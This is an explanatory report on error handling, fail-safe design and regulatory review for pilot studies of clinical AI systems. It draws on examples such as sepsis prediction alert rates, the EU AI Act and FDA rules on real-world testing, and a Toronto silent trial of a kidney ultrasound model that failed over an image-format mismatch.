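# Error handling and fail-safe design in pilot studies of AI systems with human participants

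## Pilots, prediction errors and ways of failing safely

A pilot is a limited trial of a system in its real setting, before anyone decides whether to use it widely. Hospitals pilot software that estimates which patients are about to become seriously ill, manufacturers pilot devices that adjust insulin doses, and car companies run pilots on public roads. These systems make predictions, some of which will be wrong. Error handling means detecting wrong outputs and limiting their effects. Fail-safe design, which is part of error handling, means deciding in advance what a system will do when it breaks down or when nobody can trust its output, so that the failure does as little harm as possible.

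Many pilots are also research on people, so an ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB) must approve them first. Eto's *AI HSR Risk Reference Tool*, a guide for these boards, lists error handling and safety mechanisms among the points to consider at the pilot stage.

### Silent trials and live pilots

In a silent trial, the system runs on live data, but nobody acting on the case sees its output. In a live pilot, the output can affect what happens to participants. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. They treat an evaluation as live when the decisions "have a direct impact on patient care", and otherwise describe it as running "offline" or in "shadow mode".

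A silent trial lets a hospital test how well a system works on its own patients before it can harm them. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) describe other practical uses, such as choosing the score at which the system should issue a warning and testing whether it fits into the working day. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports a silent trial in the UK's National Health Service. Radiologists could not see the system's outputs, the researchers reviewed them afterwards, and the findings informed the system's settings and safety documentation.

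A silent trial cannot measure how people respond to the system's output, because nobody acts on it. But its error counts are cleaner, since the output does not affect treatment. If a correct warning in a live pilot leads a doctor to treat a patient early, and the patient never develops the condition, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

Vasey and colleagues compare small live pilots to phase 1 and 2 drug trials, which look mainly at safety before a large phase 3 trial tests whether the drug works. A small live pilot usually has too few participants to show that a system improves anyone's health, but it can show whether the system is safe enough to continue with and how doctors and nurses actually use it. Vasey and colleagues count those users as study participants alongside the patients, because a user's experience can change how well the system works.

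### From input to action

A prediction can go wrong in the input, the model, the display, the human decision or the action that follows. A sepsis warning involves all five. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, sells a model that calculates a sepsis score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. If the score passes a threshold that the hospital has chosen, a warning appears on a screen. A clinician reads it and decides what to do, and treatment may or may not follow.

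The input is the patient's record, which may be late or incomplete. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Scores from the first hour vary a great deal when the patient has no blood count yet, so Epic recommends discarding them. This precaution is sensible, but it left no usable score for the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, that met the definition of sepsis within that first hour and without a blood count.

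Data can also be complete and correct but unlike the data the developers used to build the model, such as an X-ray distorted by a metal implant. Most models will still score such an image, and users can't tell from the score that the image is unfamiliar. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires documented stress tests with such images before a model moves from a silent trial to live use.

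Even on good, familiar data, the model will produce some wrong outputs, and how many depends partly on the threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 at the University of Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, although every site had tuned the model to its own past patients. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could get a very different mix of errors.

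The display is a source of error that is easier to overlook. Epic's sepsis score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage chance, so a nurse who misreads a score of 40 as a 40% chance of sepsis may dismiss a correct warning or act on a wrong one. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong, is another error in how people respond to the display, and later experiments in this field measure it directly.

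Finally, the response may come too late. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed data from the same Epic model while it ran silently at three hospitals around Boston. For the sepsis cases it flagged before onset, the median warning came two hours ahead, and a quarter came 45 minutes ahead or less. In that time someone has to notice the warning, examine the patient and get the drugs to the bedside. A correct warning may also be useless because the doctor has already ordered antibiotics.

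### False alarms and alert fatigue

Sensitivity and specificity describe how often a warning system errs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 people have a condition, and a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
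|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 98 (false alarms) | 114 |
| No warning | 4 (misses) | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 warnings are right, or about 14%. This surprises most people who meet it for the first time, since 80% and 90% sound like good marks. The reason is that the healthy group is 49 times the size of the sick one, so that a tenth of the healthy far outnumber four fifths of the sick. In general,

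share of warnings that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of people who have the condition. If 200 of the 1,000 had it, the same model would give 160 correct warnings and 80 false alarms, and two thirds of its warnings would be right. At the original prevalence of 2%, specificity would have to rise to about 98.4% before even half of the warnings were right. Overall accuracy is no guide at all here: the model is right about 89.8% of the 1,000 people, and a system that never gave a warning would be right about 98% of them.

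The example is close to what happens in hospitals. At the Boston hospitals, sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. With a threshold of 25, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. Of the patients it flagged, 14.5% had sepsis, or about six false alarms for every correct warning. At their four health systems, Wong and colleagues found that between 13% and 26% of warnings were correct.

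These figures count each hospital stay once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff may see several warnings about one patient. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also checked, for each hour of each stay, whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. By this count, only 4% of the warnings were correct, with 24 false alarms for each correct one. The method is harsh, because a warning that comes ten hours early counts as false. But it is probably closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences, and a pilot that reports only the figures per stay will understate the burden on staff.

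Misses are harder to study than false alarms. A miss produces no alert, so researchers have to follow up everyone the system did not flag. Misses are also few in number. In the example above, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is about 8% to 12%, based on 98 false alarms among 980 healthy people. The interval for sensitivity is much wider, about 56% to 94%, because it is based on 16 correct warnings among only 20 sick people. A small pilot can therefore produce a reassuring sensitivity estimate largely by luck.

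People who receive many uninformative warnings become less likely to act on any of them, an effect known as alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, note that clinicians in earlier studies overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts in their computer systems. Many of those overrides were justified, but some led to serious harm. Ancker and colleagues investigated whether clinicians were overloaded, with too little time to pick out the useful alerts, or had become desensitized to alerts they had seen many times before. Overload would call for fewer useless alerts, and desensitization for newer-looking ones.

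Ancker and colleagues examined about 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder that a clinician received per visit, the likelihood of accepting any given reminder fell by 30%. It fell by a further 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats about the same patient. Newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over the months, which is evidence against desensitization. However, that test covered only six reminders, and an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite found a decline from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The data are also observational and concern reminders and drug alerts, not a predictive model's warnings. Still, the overload finding is worrying for a system that is wrong six times out of seven, because its false alarms may make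 clinicians less attentive to its correct warnings.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. No threshold removes both, so a pilot needs other safeguards.

### The main safeguards

Input checks test data before the model uses it, and reject inputs that have missing or implausible values or are unlike the model's training data. Epic's rule about the blood count is one example.

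Abstention means that the system declines to give a prediction and passes the case on. Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, describe a system for diabetic eye disease that analyses the same image several times with random parts of the network switched off, and refers the image to an expert if the answers vary too much. The referrals caught 75% of the images that the system would have misclassified. As Aziz and colleagues point out, this figure means little without the number of referrals, since a system that referred every image would catch 100%. (Conformal prediction, a more formal way of deciding when to abstain, comes up in the San Diego sepsis case.)

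Limits on action restrict what the system can do, whatever its output, for example by setting a maximum dose or speed. Human override is a person's power to reject, change or stop what the system proposes or does. It only helps if that person has the time and information to use it.

A safe state is a condition, chosen to limit harm, that a system enters when it fails or cannot be trusted. The fallback is the person, rule or older procedure that takes over when the system stops or abstains.

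Monitoring means watching inputs, outputs and results during use for single errors and for drift, a change over time in data or practice that makes a model less accurate. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and reports on medical AI after development and concluded that monitoring was more useful when it was tied to a procedure for correcting problems, but found little direct evidence from live use. A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which the investigators pause or end the study. This matters because people who have spent years on a system are badly placed to decide, halfway through a study, how much harm is too much.

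The right safe state depends on the setting. Switching off is reasonable for a sepsis model, because the ward can go back to its ordinary checks and patients are roughly where they would have been without the model, provided that staff are still in the habit of checking. Pausing an insulin pump protects someone whose blood sugar is falling, but a person with type 1 diabetes who goes without insulin for many hours can become dangerously ill, so the pump needs a safe state that keeps delivering insulin in some simpler way. A self-driving car that brakes to a halt may be safe in a car park but in great danger in the fast lane of a motorway. Handing control to a human driver is no better if the driver has been looking at a phone and has two seconds to react. Designers therefore have to ask what happens to the person in the minutes and hours after the system stops, and who will be there to take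 over.

### The order of preference in ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of medical devices, ranks safeguards in order of preference, as the British standards body BSI explains in *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*. The manufacturer should first try to make the device inherently safe, so that the hazardous situation cannot arise, for example by designing it without sharp edges. Where that is impossible, the manufacturer adds protective measures, such as covers, barriers and alarms. The manufacturer turns to information for safety (warnings, instructions and training) only if those measures do not reduce the risk enough.

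For the sepsis model, safety by design might mean keeping it disconnected from the drug-ordering system, so that it cannot order an antibiotic by mistake. Input checks and abstention would come next, as protective measures. Teaching nurses that the score is not a percentage would be information for safety, which comes last because it works only as long as each nurse remembers it on a busy night. The standard also classes alarms as protective measures, but like training, they depend on people to respond, so alert fatigue weakens them.

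The manufacturer must then verify that each measure is in place and works, and estimate the remaining risk. If that risk is still unacceptable and further controls are impracticable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the device's benefits. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer can only change the design, restrict the intended use (for instance, by excluding vulnerable patients) or abandon the device.

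The standard also requires a check that the safeguards do not themselves introduce new risks. One such safeguard is muting repeated warnings, which Wong and colleagues recommend to reduce the burden on staff. Evidence about repeated reminders suggests that it should help. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each warning, the model's ability to tell higher-risk from lower-risk patients fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. They think this is probably because patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and the mute then suppresses a later, correct warning. The simulation covered one hospital group and used a version of the model that nobody had tuned to local patients, so the damage may be smaller elsewhere. A hospital that plans to mute warnings would have to test the mute along with the model.

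## What ethics boards and the law require of a pilot

An ethics board judges a pilot mostly from a written plan. Since 2024, American specialists in research ethics have published several guides for boards reviewing plans that involve AI. The law adds conditions, which in the European Union apply to AI systems classed as high-risk and in the United States depend mainly on whether the software counts as a medical device.

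### Review in three stages

Eto divides an AI project into three stages of increasing risk. In the first, researchers collect data and explore an idea. In the second, called "Pilot/Validation", they test the model's performance in a controlled setting. In the third, they run clinical trials or put the system into use, where it directly affects decisions about care. The stages are meant to ensure that systems that could hurt someone are reviewed thoroughly, without requiring a heavy review of early work on stored data.

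*Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for treating AI separately. Ethics boards developed to protect the individual participants in a study, but much of the risk of an AI project falls on the larger population whose care the finished system will influence.

The Multi-Regional Clinical Trials (MRCT) Center, an American group that works on the conduct of medical research, calls the same stages discovery, translation and deployment in its *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025). Translation means testing the model's accuracy and looking for risks before anyone uses it in a clinic. Deployment means using the tested system in a study where it could change a participant's diagnosis or treatment.

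On 29 August 2025 the University of Washington adopted the scheme for studies that its medical school leads and that enrol its patients or use their data. Its board reviews one stage at a time, and researchers must submit a new application or an amendment before moving to the next. Studies in the first two stages usually qualify for expedited review, while third-stage studies are more likely to go to the full board. The MRCT Center credits the stages to a 2024 white paper by Eto and two colleagues, and Eto sat on the center's task force. Washington drew on both the white paper and the center's work, so these documents are not independent endorsements of the idea.

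Frameworks differ on which stage a pilot belongs in. Eto puts pilots in the second stage, as does an appendix to the MRCT framework, which lists "piloting" under translation and compares that stage to a phase 2 drug trial. But Washington does not allow a second-stage study to affect anyone's healthcare, treatment or clinical decisions. A silent trial can therefore be a second-stage study there, while a live pilot belongs in the third stage, however few patients it involves. A team that filed its live pilot under stage 2 because it was called a pilot would be asking for a lighter review than Washington's rules allow.

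This also affects when a board can review error handling. A silent trial can test input checks and abstention, which happen inside the software, but not human override or the fallback. A board that approved all the safeguards at the second stage would have to review human override and the fallback again at the third, and Washington's rule of one stage at a time gives it the chance to do so.

### Questions about errors

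The most direct question in the MRCT Center's framework is how researchers will notice and respond to unexpected events related to the system's output. In a sepsis study, the researchers might answer that a named doctor will review every death on the ward within a day and can switch off the system's warnings. Under the framework, boards should also ask that investigators and clinicians check an output promptly, before it influences a participant's care. The plan should specify when a clinician ought to intervene and how staff will learn the system's limits.

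Some models keep learning during a study, so the model in use after three months may differ from the one the board approved. For these models, the MRCT Center wants researchers to set thresholds in advance for deciding whether the algorithm has changed. If the risk to participants has changed too, the study goes back to the board. Researchers can also agree to fall back to an earlier version that performed acceptably.

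The framework leaves the researchers and the board to set the numerical thresholds, which are hard to choose. Suppose a plan calls for renewed review if sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. Among 20 sick participants, that drop means two more missed cases, which could easily happen by chance. A tight threshold will halt small pilots for no reason, while a loose one may let real harm continue.

Human review also has limits. A doctor has time to read a biopsy recommendation and reject it, but nobody can check every adjustment an insulin pump makes overnight. For such a system, a board would do better to ask what limits there are on its actions and whether it has an automatic safe state.

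The University of Washington also requires the consent form to explain what the AI does in the study, whether it is fixed or keeps learning, and, where relevant, whether a person will review its outputs before they influence decisions. The form must describe the known risks, including incorrect predictions, and the safeguards against them.

### How much a form can secure

An ethics board's questions can establish that researchers have thought about a failure, but not that the safeguard works. For example, a sepsis model might stop receiving laboratory results at three in the morning. The researchers could write in their plan that "clinicians will revert to usual practice", and this would answer the question on the form. But they can only find out whether the nurses would notice that the results had stopped by cutting the feed in a test and watching.

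A board could ask for a record of a test in which the input failed, noting what appeared on the screen and who responded. ISO 14971 requires this kind of verification of device manufacturers. The MRCT framework includes the question of whether researchers have done adequate testing before deployment, but the board has to decide what is adequate. The MRCT Center also warns that boards may not get complete information when a company keeps its algorithm secret. Boards can call in experts, as Washington's generally does for second- and third-stage studies.

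The evidence that the scheme improves review is thin. Eto reports testing the risk tool at more than 23 institutions and finding a 21% improvement in reviewers' confidence. The figure comes from the tool's developer and was published without an explanation of how confidence was measured. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that reviews improved, because a reviewer with a checklist may feel more confident but be no better at noticing that a study has no fallback. A more useful experiment would give boards plans with known flaws, let half the boards use the tool, and count the flaws each group found.

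The questions on the board's forms are still useful, because a researcher who has to write down who will answer an alarm on a Sunday may discover that nobody is assigned to do it. But the forms mostly require descriptions of safeguards, and a board that wants safeguards that work has to ask for test results.

### Article 60 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as law enforcement or border control, or because it is part of a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. Article 60 sets conditions for testing high-risk systems in the real world before they go on the market. It covers tests outside "regulatory sandboxes", which are testing schemes that authorities supervise.

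artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* sets out what the provider, the company or body that develops the system, must do before a test. The provider writes a testing plan and submits it to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products. The plan must describe the test's aims and methods, when and where it will run, who will take part, and how the provider will monitor it. In most cases the provider must also register the test in an EU database. A test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six after giving notice. The provider must still go through ethics review where EU or national law requires it.

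If the authority does not answer within 30 days, even because it is overworked, the test counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. This is an odd default for a law about safeguards, since a careful designer makes a sepsis model stop when it receives no data. An ethics board may still catch a bad plan, so the weakness matters most for tests that no board reviews.

Once a test is running, participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can ask for their personal data to be permanently deleted, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*. Withdrawal does not affect what has already been done. The people who oversee the test must have suitable qualifications, training and authority. Point (k) of the article's fourth paragraph requires that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively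 reversed and disregarded". The version of Article 61 that Mishcon de Reya reproduces requires the consent information to explain how participants can ask for this.

Article 60 also requires the provider to report any serious incident to the authority and immediately take measures to reduce the harm. If the provider cannot reduce the harm, it must suspend the test until it can, or end the test. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system if the test is ended for this reason. Article 76 gives the authorities powers to make sure that tests follow the rules (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 76*).

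Medical devices came under Article 60 only in July 2026. The article previously applied to the uses in Annex III, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to products under Section A of Annex I, which still lists the medical device laws. Existing EU and national rules on testing these products still apply, so a company that pilots a diagnostic device must now meet two sets of conditions.

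The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, and Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the European Union postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. A company could therefore run a pilot in 2027 to check its device against requirements that do not yet bind it. The postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk, so it is somewhat unclear how firmly Article 60 binds anyone before those rules apply.

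### A biopsy already taken

The protection offered by the reversibility condition, which sounds like the strongest safeguard in Article 60, depends on how the condition is read. Suppose a model in a live pilot marks a shadow on a scan as probable cancer. A doctor takes a biopsy, the tissue is healthy, and the patient gets an infection from the needle. It is unclear whether anyone could then "effectively" reverse the model's output.

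On a narrow reading, only the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions must be reversible, and the pilot passes because the hospital can delete the prediction and ignore it from then on. Almost any pilot would pass this test, since a hospital can delete nearly anything from a record. On a broad reading, the consequences must be reversible too, and the pilot fails because nobody can put the tissue back or undo the infection. This reading would rule out live pilots of any system that influences surgery, biopsies or many drug treatments, including some systems that would be safer than current practice.

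The more workable reading, which lies between these, is that people must be able to reject the output before anyone does something irreversible because of it. For the biopsy, a doctor must look at the scan independently, have time to disagree, and be able to cancel the procedure without giving the software a reason. The word "effectively" gives this reading some support, since a right to disregard advice is of little use to someone who sees the advice only after the biopsy has begun. The European Commission's *Recital 141* lists the condition among the "additional safeguards" for participants but does not specify how far it extends.

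Even this interpretation works better for false alarms than for misses. If the model marks a real tumour as harmless and the doctor cancels the biopsy, the hospital can reverse the output at any time, but someone first has to discover that it was wrong. By then the patient may have lost months. A pilot could avoid this problem by running as a silent trial, or guard against it by having a second person read some or all of the scans the model has cleared, though Article 60 does not spell out a second read.

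### Cars and machinery under Article 60a

Section B of Annex I covers other regulated products, including cars and aircraft. In 2026 the European Union moved machinery into it from Section A and created Article 60a, which lets each member state allow real-world tests of Section B products. A state that does so must write its own framework and notify the Commission before using it. The framework must include the conditions in points (d) to (j) of Article 60. This list omits the earlier points on approval and registration, and the reversibility condition in point (k).

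| Condition | Annex III uses and Section A products, such as medical devices (Article 60) | Section B products, such as cars (Article 60a) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing plan | Provider submits it to the authority | Provider and authority must agree on it |
| Silence counts as approval after 30 days | Yes, unless national law differs | No such rule |
| Registration in the EU database | Yes | Not on the list |
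| Six months, with one extension | Yes | Yes |
| Qualified people oversee the test | Yes | Yes |
| Participants may withdraw | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs can be reversed and disregarded | Yes | Not on the list |

Article 60a is the stricter of the two on approval, because a plan needs the authority's agreement and cannot go through just because nobody replied. The loss of point (k), which covered both reversing and disregarding a system's output, is harder to judge. The regulation doesn't explain the omission, but an obvious reason is that nobody can reverse a car's decision to brake half a second after it has braked. If so, the drafters dropped more than they needed to, since a driver can often disregard what the car proposes and take the wheel. Qualified oversight stays on the list, and each framework must ensure a high level of protection for health and safety. A member state can therefore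 still demand a working human override, though the EU text does not oblige it to. The road-test crashes described later in this report show what can happen when oversight exists only on paper.

### Investigational devices in the United States

American law addresses the same problem through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Its rules for studies of devices not yet on the market are in title 21, part 812 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 812), available online in the eCFR as *Investigational Device Exemptions*.

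The first question under these rules is whether the device poses a "significant risk". It does if it presents a potential for serious risk to a participant's health, safety or welfare, for instance by sustaining life or playing an important part in diagnosis or treatment. The sponsor of a study of a significant-risk device, usually the manufacturer, must apply to the FDA as well as to an ethics board. The eCFR's *§ 812.30 FDA action on applications* sets a waiting period of 30 days from the day the FDA receives the application. An EU authority's silence can count as approval after the same period.

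For other devices, the sponsor explains briefly to the ethics board why the risk is not significant. If the board approves the study, the sponsor doesn't need to apply to the FDA unless the agency asks it to, but it must still label the device, obtain consent, monitor the study and keep records. Whether the sponsor must apply therefore depends largely on the board's judgement of risk. That judgement is difficult for a prediction system because the software never touches the patient, and the danger comes from what a doctor does, or fails to do, after reading the screen.

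Some studies of diagnostic devices are exempt from nearly all of these rules. To qualify, the testing must be noninvasive, must not require an invasive sampling procedure that presents significant risk, and must not introduce energy into the body. The researchers must also confirm any diagnosis with an established method. A pilot that sent people for risky biopsies because of the model's output would have trouble claiming the exemption. The eCFR text thus addresses the irreversible step in advance, based on the risk of the procedure, whereas the test in Article 60 is whether someone could reverse the output.

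The rules on harm during a study depend on whether the harm is an "unanticipated adverse device effect". This means a serious effect on health, a life-threatening problem or a death that is associated with the device and whose nature, severity or frequency was not identified in the study plan. It also covers other unanticipated serious problems that affect participants' rights, safety or welfare. What counts as unanticipated therefore depends partly on the plan. If the plan includes a prediction that the model will miss 20% of sepsis cases, and a patient is harmed after a miss, the harm may not count as unanticipated. It would count if the plan did not mention misses, or if misses were much more common than predicted.

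In a small pilot, it is hard to establish that errors are "more common than predicted". With 20 sick participants and an expected miss rate of 20%, there should be about four misses, but seven or more would occur by chance about 9% of the time. A sponsor could therefore attribute seven misses to bad luck, either honestly or to avoid looking further. A silent trial beforehand would give the plan a measured error rate, and a stopping rule would define how many misses are too many.

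The eCFR's *§ 812.150 Reports* gives the investigator, usually the doctor running the study, at most 10 working days to report an unanticipated effect to the sponsor and the ethics board. FindLaw's copy of the regulations requires the sponsor to evaluate the effect immediately. If the sponsor decides that the effect presents an unreasonable risk, it must end the study, or the part that creates the risk, as soon as possible, and no later than five working days after that decision or 15 working days after first hearing of the effect, whichever comes first. The 1998 edition on govinfo requires the sponsor to get approval from both the ethics board and the FDA before resuming a study ended for this reason.

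If everyone takes the longest time allowed, 25 working days (five weeks) can pass between the investigator's discovery and the end of the study. In that time, a sepsis model that scores each patient every 15 minutes would produce 3,360 more scores for every occupied bed. The rules say "as soon as possible", and most investigators would act faster, but deadlines written for implants and instruments are slow for software that repeats the same mistake on every patient. A pilot needs someone on the ward with the authority and the means to switch the system off within minutes, while the formal process continues.

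### When decision-support software is not a device

All of this applies only to medical devices, and in 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency now interprets the exclusion. It replaces a 2022 version, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes.

The MRCT Center lists the four criteria, all of which the software must meet to stay outside the definition:

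- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or advises a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads scans is a medical device. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* says companies should also expect their software to be treated as a device if it gives time-critical directives or does not show the basis for its output. Tools for patients and caregivers are generally devices too, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics.

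A sepsis score is a harder case. Its use of ordinary hospital records favours exclusion, but it is used in urgent situations, and a nurse who sees only a number cannot review the reasons for it. The company might reply that a score provides information without directing anyone to act.

Under the 2026 version, the FDA will no longer enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). This is reasonable when there is only one right treatment. But the software has to be right about that, and a doctor who sees one option has less to prompt a second thought than a doctor who sees three. The experiments with deliberately wrong advice test the assumption behind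 the fourth criterion, that professionals who can check a recommendation will do so.

Ethics boards also have to keep up with regulatory changes. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that on 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The MRCT framework and Washington's guidance, both from 2025, refer boards to the withdrawn FDA guidance.

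Software outside the device rules can still need ethics review, but only if the pilot is research. The federal definition of research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and the MRCT Center notes that work to improve a hospital's own processes usually falls outside it. A hospital that tries out a records-based warning tool only to improve its own care may therefore not need approval from the FDA or an ethics board. Its patients face the same false alarms and missed cases as participants in a formal study, but without a consent form or outside review of the plan, and the hospital decides whether to set a stopping rule.

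## A silent trial of a kidney model at a Toronto children's hospital

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of one or both kidneys that develops when urine does not drain properly. In most infants it goes away without treatment, but some have an obstruction that needs surgery, and doctors can't easily tell which infants need it. They usually repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years. Some children also have a more invasive test that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle in a vein and a catheter in the bladder.

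Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto built a model to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys would need surgery. The model failed completely when they ran it on new patients. The researchers reported the failure and its cause in *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022).

### The first silent trial

The model takes two still images of a kidney, one lengthwise and one crosswise, and returns the probability of an obstruction. The original data included 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children, and the developers held back a random fifth of the scans for testing.

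On those scans the model had an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen case with the condition higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The clinicians wanted to catch at least 90% of obstructed kidneys, because a miss would be especially harmful. At the threshold chosen for this target, sensitivity was 92% and specificity was 69%.

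The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. The clinical team saw the children and made decisions as usual. A separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit and recorded its predictions without showing them to the clinicians. The researchers later looked up which children had surgery and counted the kidneys operated on as obstructed. Of the 523 new scans, 136 showed kidneys that needed surgery.

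The AUROC fell to 0.50. The model had flagged every scan, which made its sensitivity 100% and its specificity zero. A team that looked only at sensitivity would have seen an improvement from 92% to 100%.

In a live pilot, the model would have wrongly flagged all 387 unobstructed scans. Doctors would probably have noticed within days that it flagged every child, so the harm might have been small. A model that failed on one child in five would be harder to catch and more dangerous.

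### The cause of the failure

The researchers had three possible explanations. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61 in the original data. Right kidneys made up 42% of obstructed kidneys, up from 36%. The new images also looked different, even after the same processing.

The differences in age and side were statistically significant but did not explain the failure. When the researchers gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, the AUROC rose only to 0.51. It reached 0.57 when they blanked out the ages and 0.54 when they blanked out the sides, but the model still flagged nearly every scan.

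The problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the processed images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC on the same patients rose to 0.84, or 0.85 with age and side included. This was probably because JPEG compression leaves faint traces in an image, and the network had been trained only on images with those traces.

The original test could not have exposed this problem, because the held-back images were in the same format as the training images. An input check that rejected unfamiliar file types would have caught it on the first day. The case also shows why researchers should test a suspected cause by correcting it. If the team had accepted the age difference as the explanation, it might have attributed a software fault to the patients' ages.

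*Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) separates two reasons why a model does worse on live data. One is drift, and the other is a difference between the data systems the developers used and the ones that supply the model in the hospital. Kwong and colleagues call all three of their suspected causes "dataset drift", but the file format is a difference in data systems. The distinction matters because a team can often fix its data systems quickly, while a change in the patients may require retraining.

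Most models lose much less accuracy than this. *DEPLOYR* reports a silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results, in which AUROC was generally several percentage points lower than on stored data. One possible cause was that some data that appeared available in the hospital's data warehouse could not be retrieved at the moment of prediction. In *From prediction to practice*, the AUROC of a model that predicts missed MRI appointments fell from 0.65 to 0.61 over a 13-month silent test on 5,882 appointments. Part of that drop was due to ordinary drift in the mix of appointments; prostate scans, for instance, rose from 2% or 3% of the total to 5%.

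### The second silent trial

The researchers then retrained the model on both the original data and the first trial's data, and tested it on 711 more scans from 202 children. This second trial is the only fair test of the repair, because the researchers had found the repair using the first trial's data.

The AUROC was 0.92 with images alone and 0.91 with age and side added, so the extra information did not help. The image-only version had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 52%. It flagged about 74 of the 75 obstructed kidneys and about 305 of the 636 unobstructed ones, so only about one flag in five was correct. But it cleared about 330 scans and was wrong about only one of them, so its main use would be to spare children further tests.

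These figures are less certain than they look because the 75 obstructed scans came from only 28 children, and Kwong and colleagues treated repeated scans of one child as if they were independent.

Cincinnati Children's reports in *AI Tool Transforms Hydronephrosis Diagnosis* that a later model, which began at SickKids, was more than 90% accurate at several North American children's hospitals. Cincinnati Children's employs the researcher who led that work, so this is a developer's own account.

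### The steps of a silent trial

In a silent trial, researchers first connect the model to the live systems that would supply its data in real use, with the same delays and gaps. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan for doing this in the 42-bed intensive care unit at SickKids, where a model uses data from bedside monitors to estimate how likely each child is to deteriorate. The team replayed old recordings through the new software to check that it gave the same results as their existing program. They also planned to log every system failure. Half of the measurements passed through the software in under five seconds, but a tenth took more than a minute, a delay that a test on stored data would not reveal.

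Next, the researchers lock the model so that they test the version they would use. If they retrained it halfway through, the error counts would combine results from two models. Kwong and colleagues avoided this by testing the original model, repairing it, and then testing the repaired version on new data.

Researchers then have to store the predictions and compare them with what happens to the patients. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run on 1,052 admissions at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model predicted each child's length of stay on admission, and the researchers compared this prediction, which clinicians could not see, with the actual stay. According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the length of a silent trial depends on how common the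 outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. Researchers can check predictions in a sepsis trial within a day or two, but in a kidney trial they may have to wait months or years.

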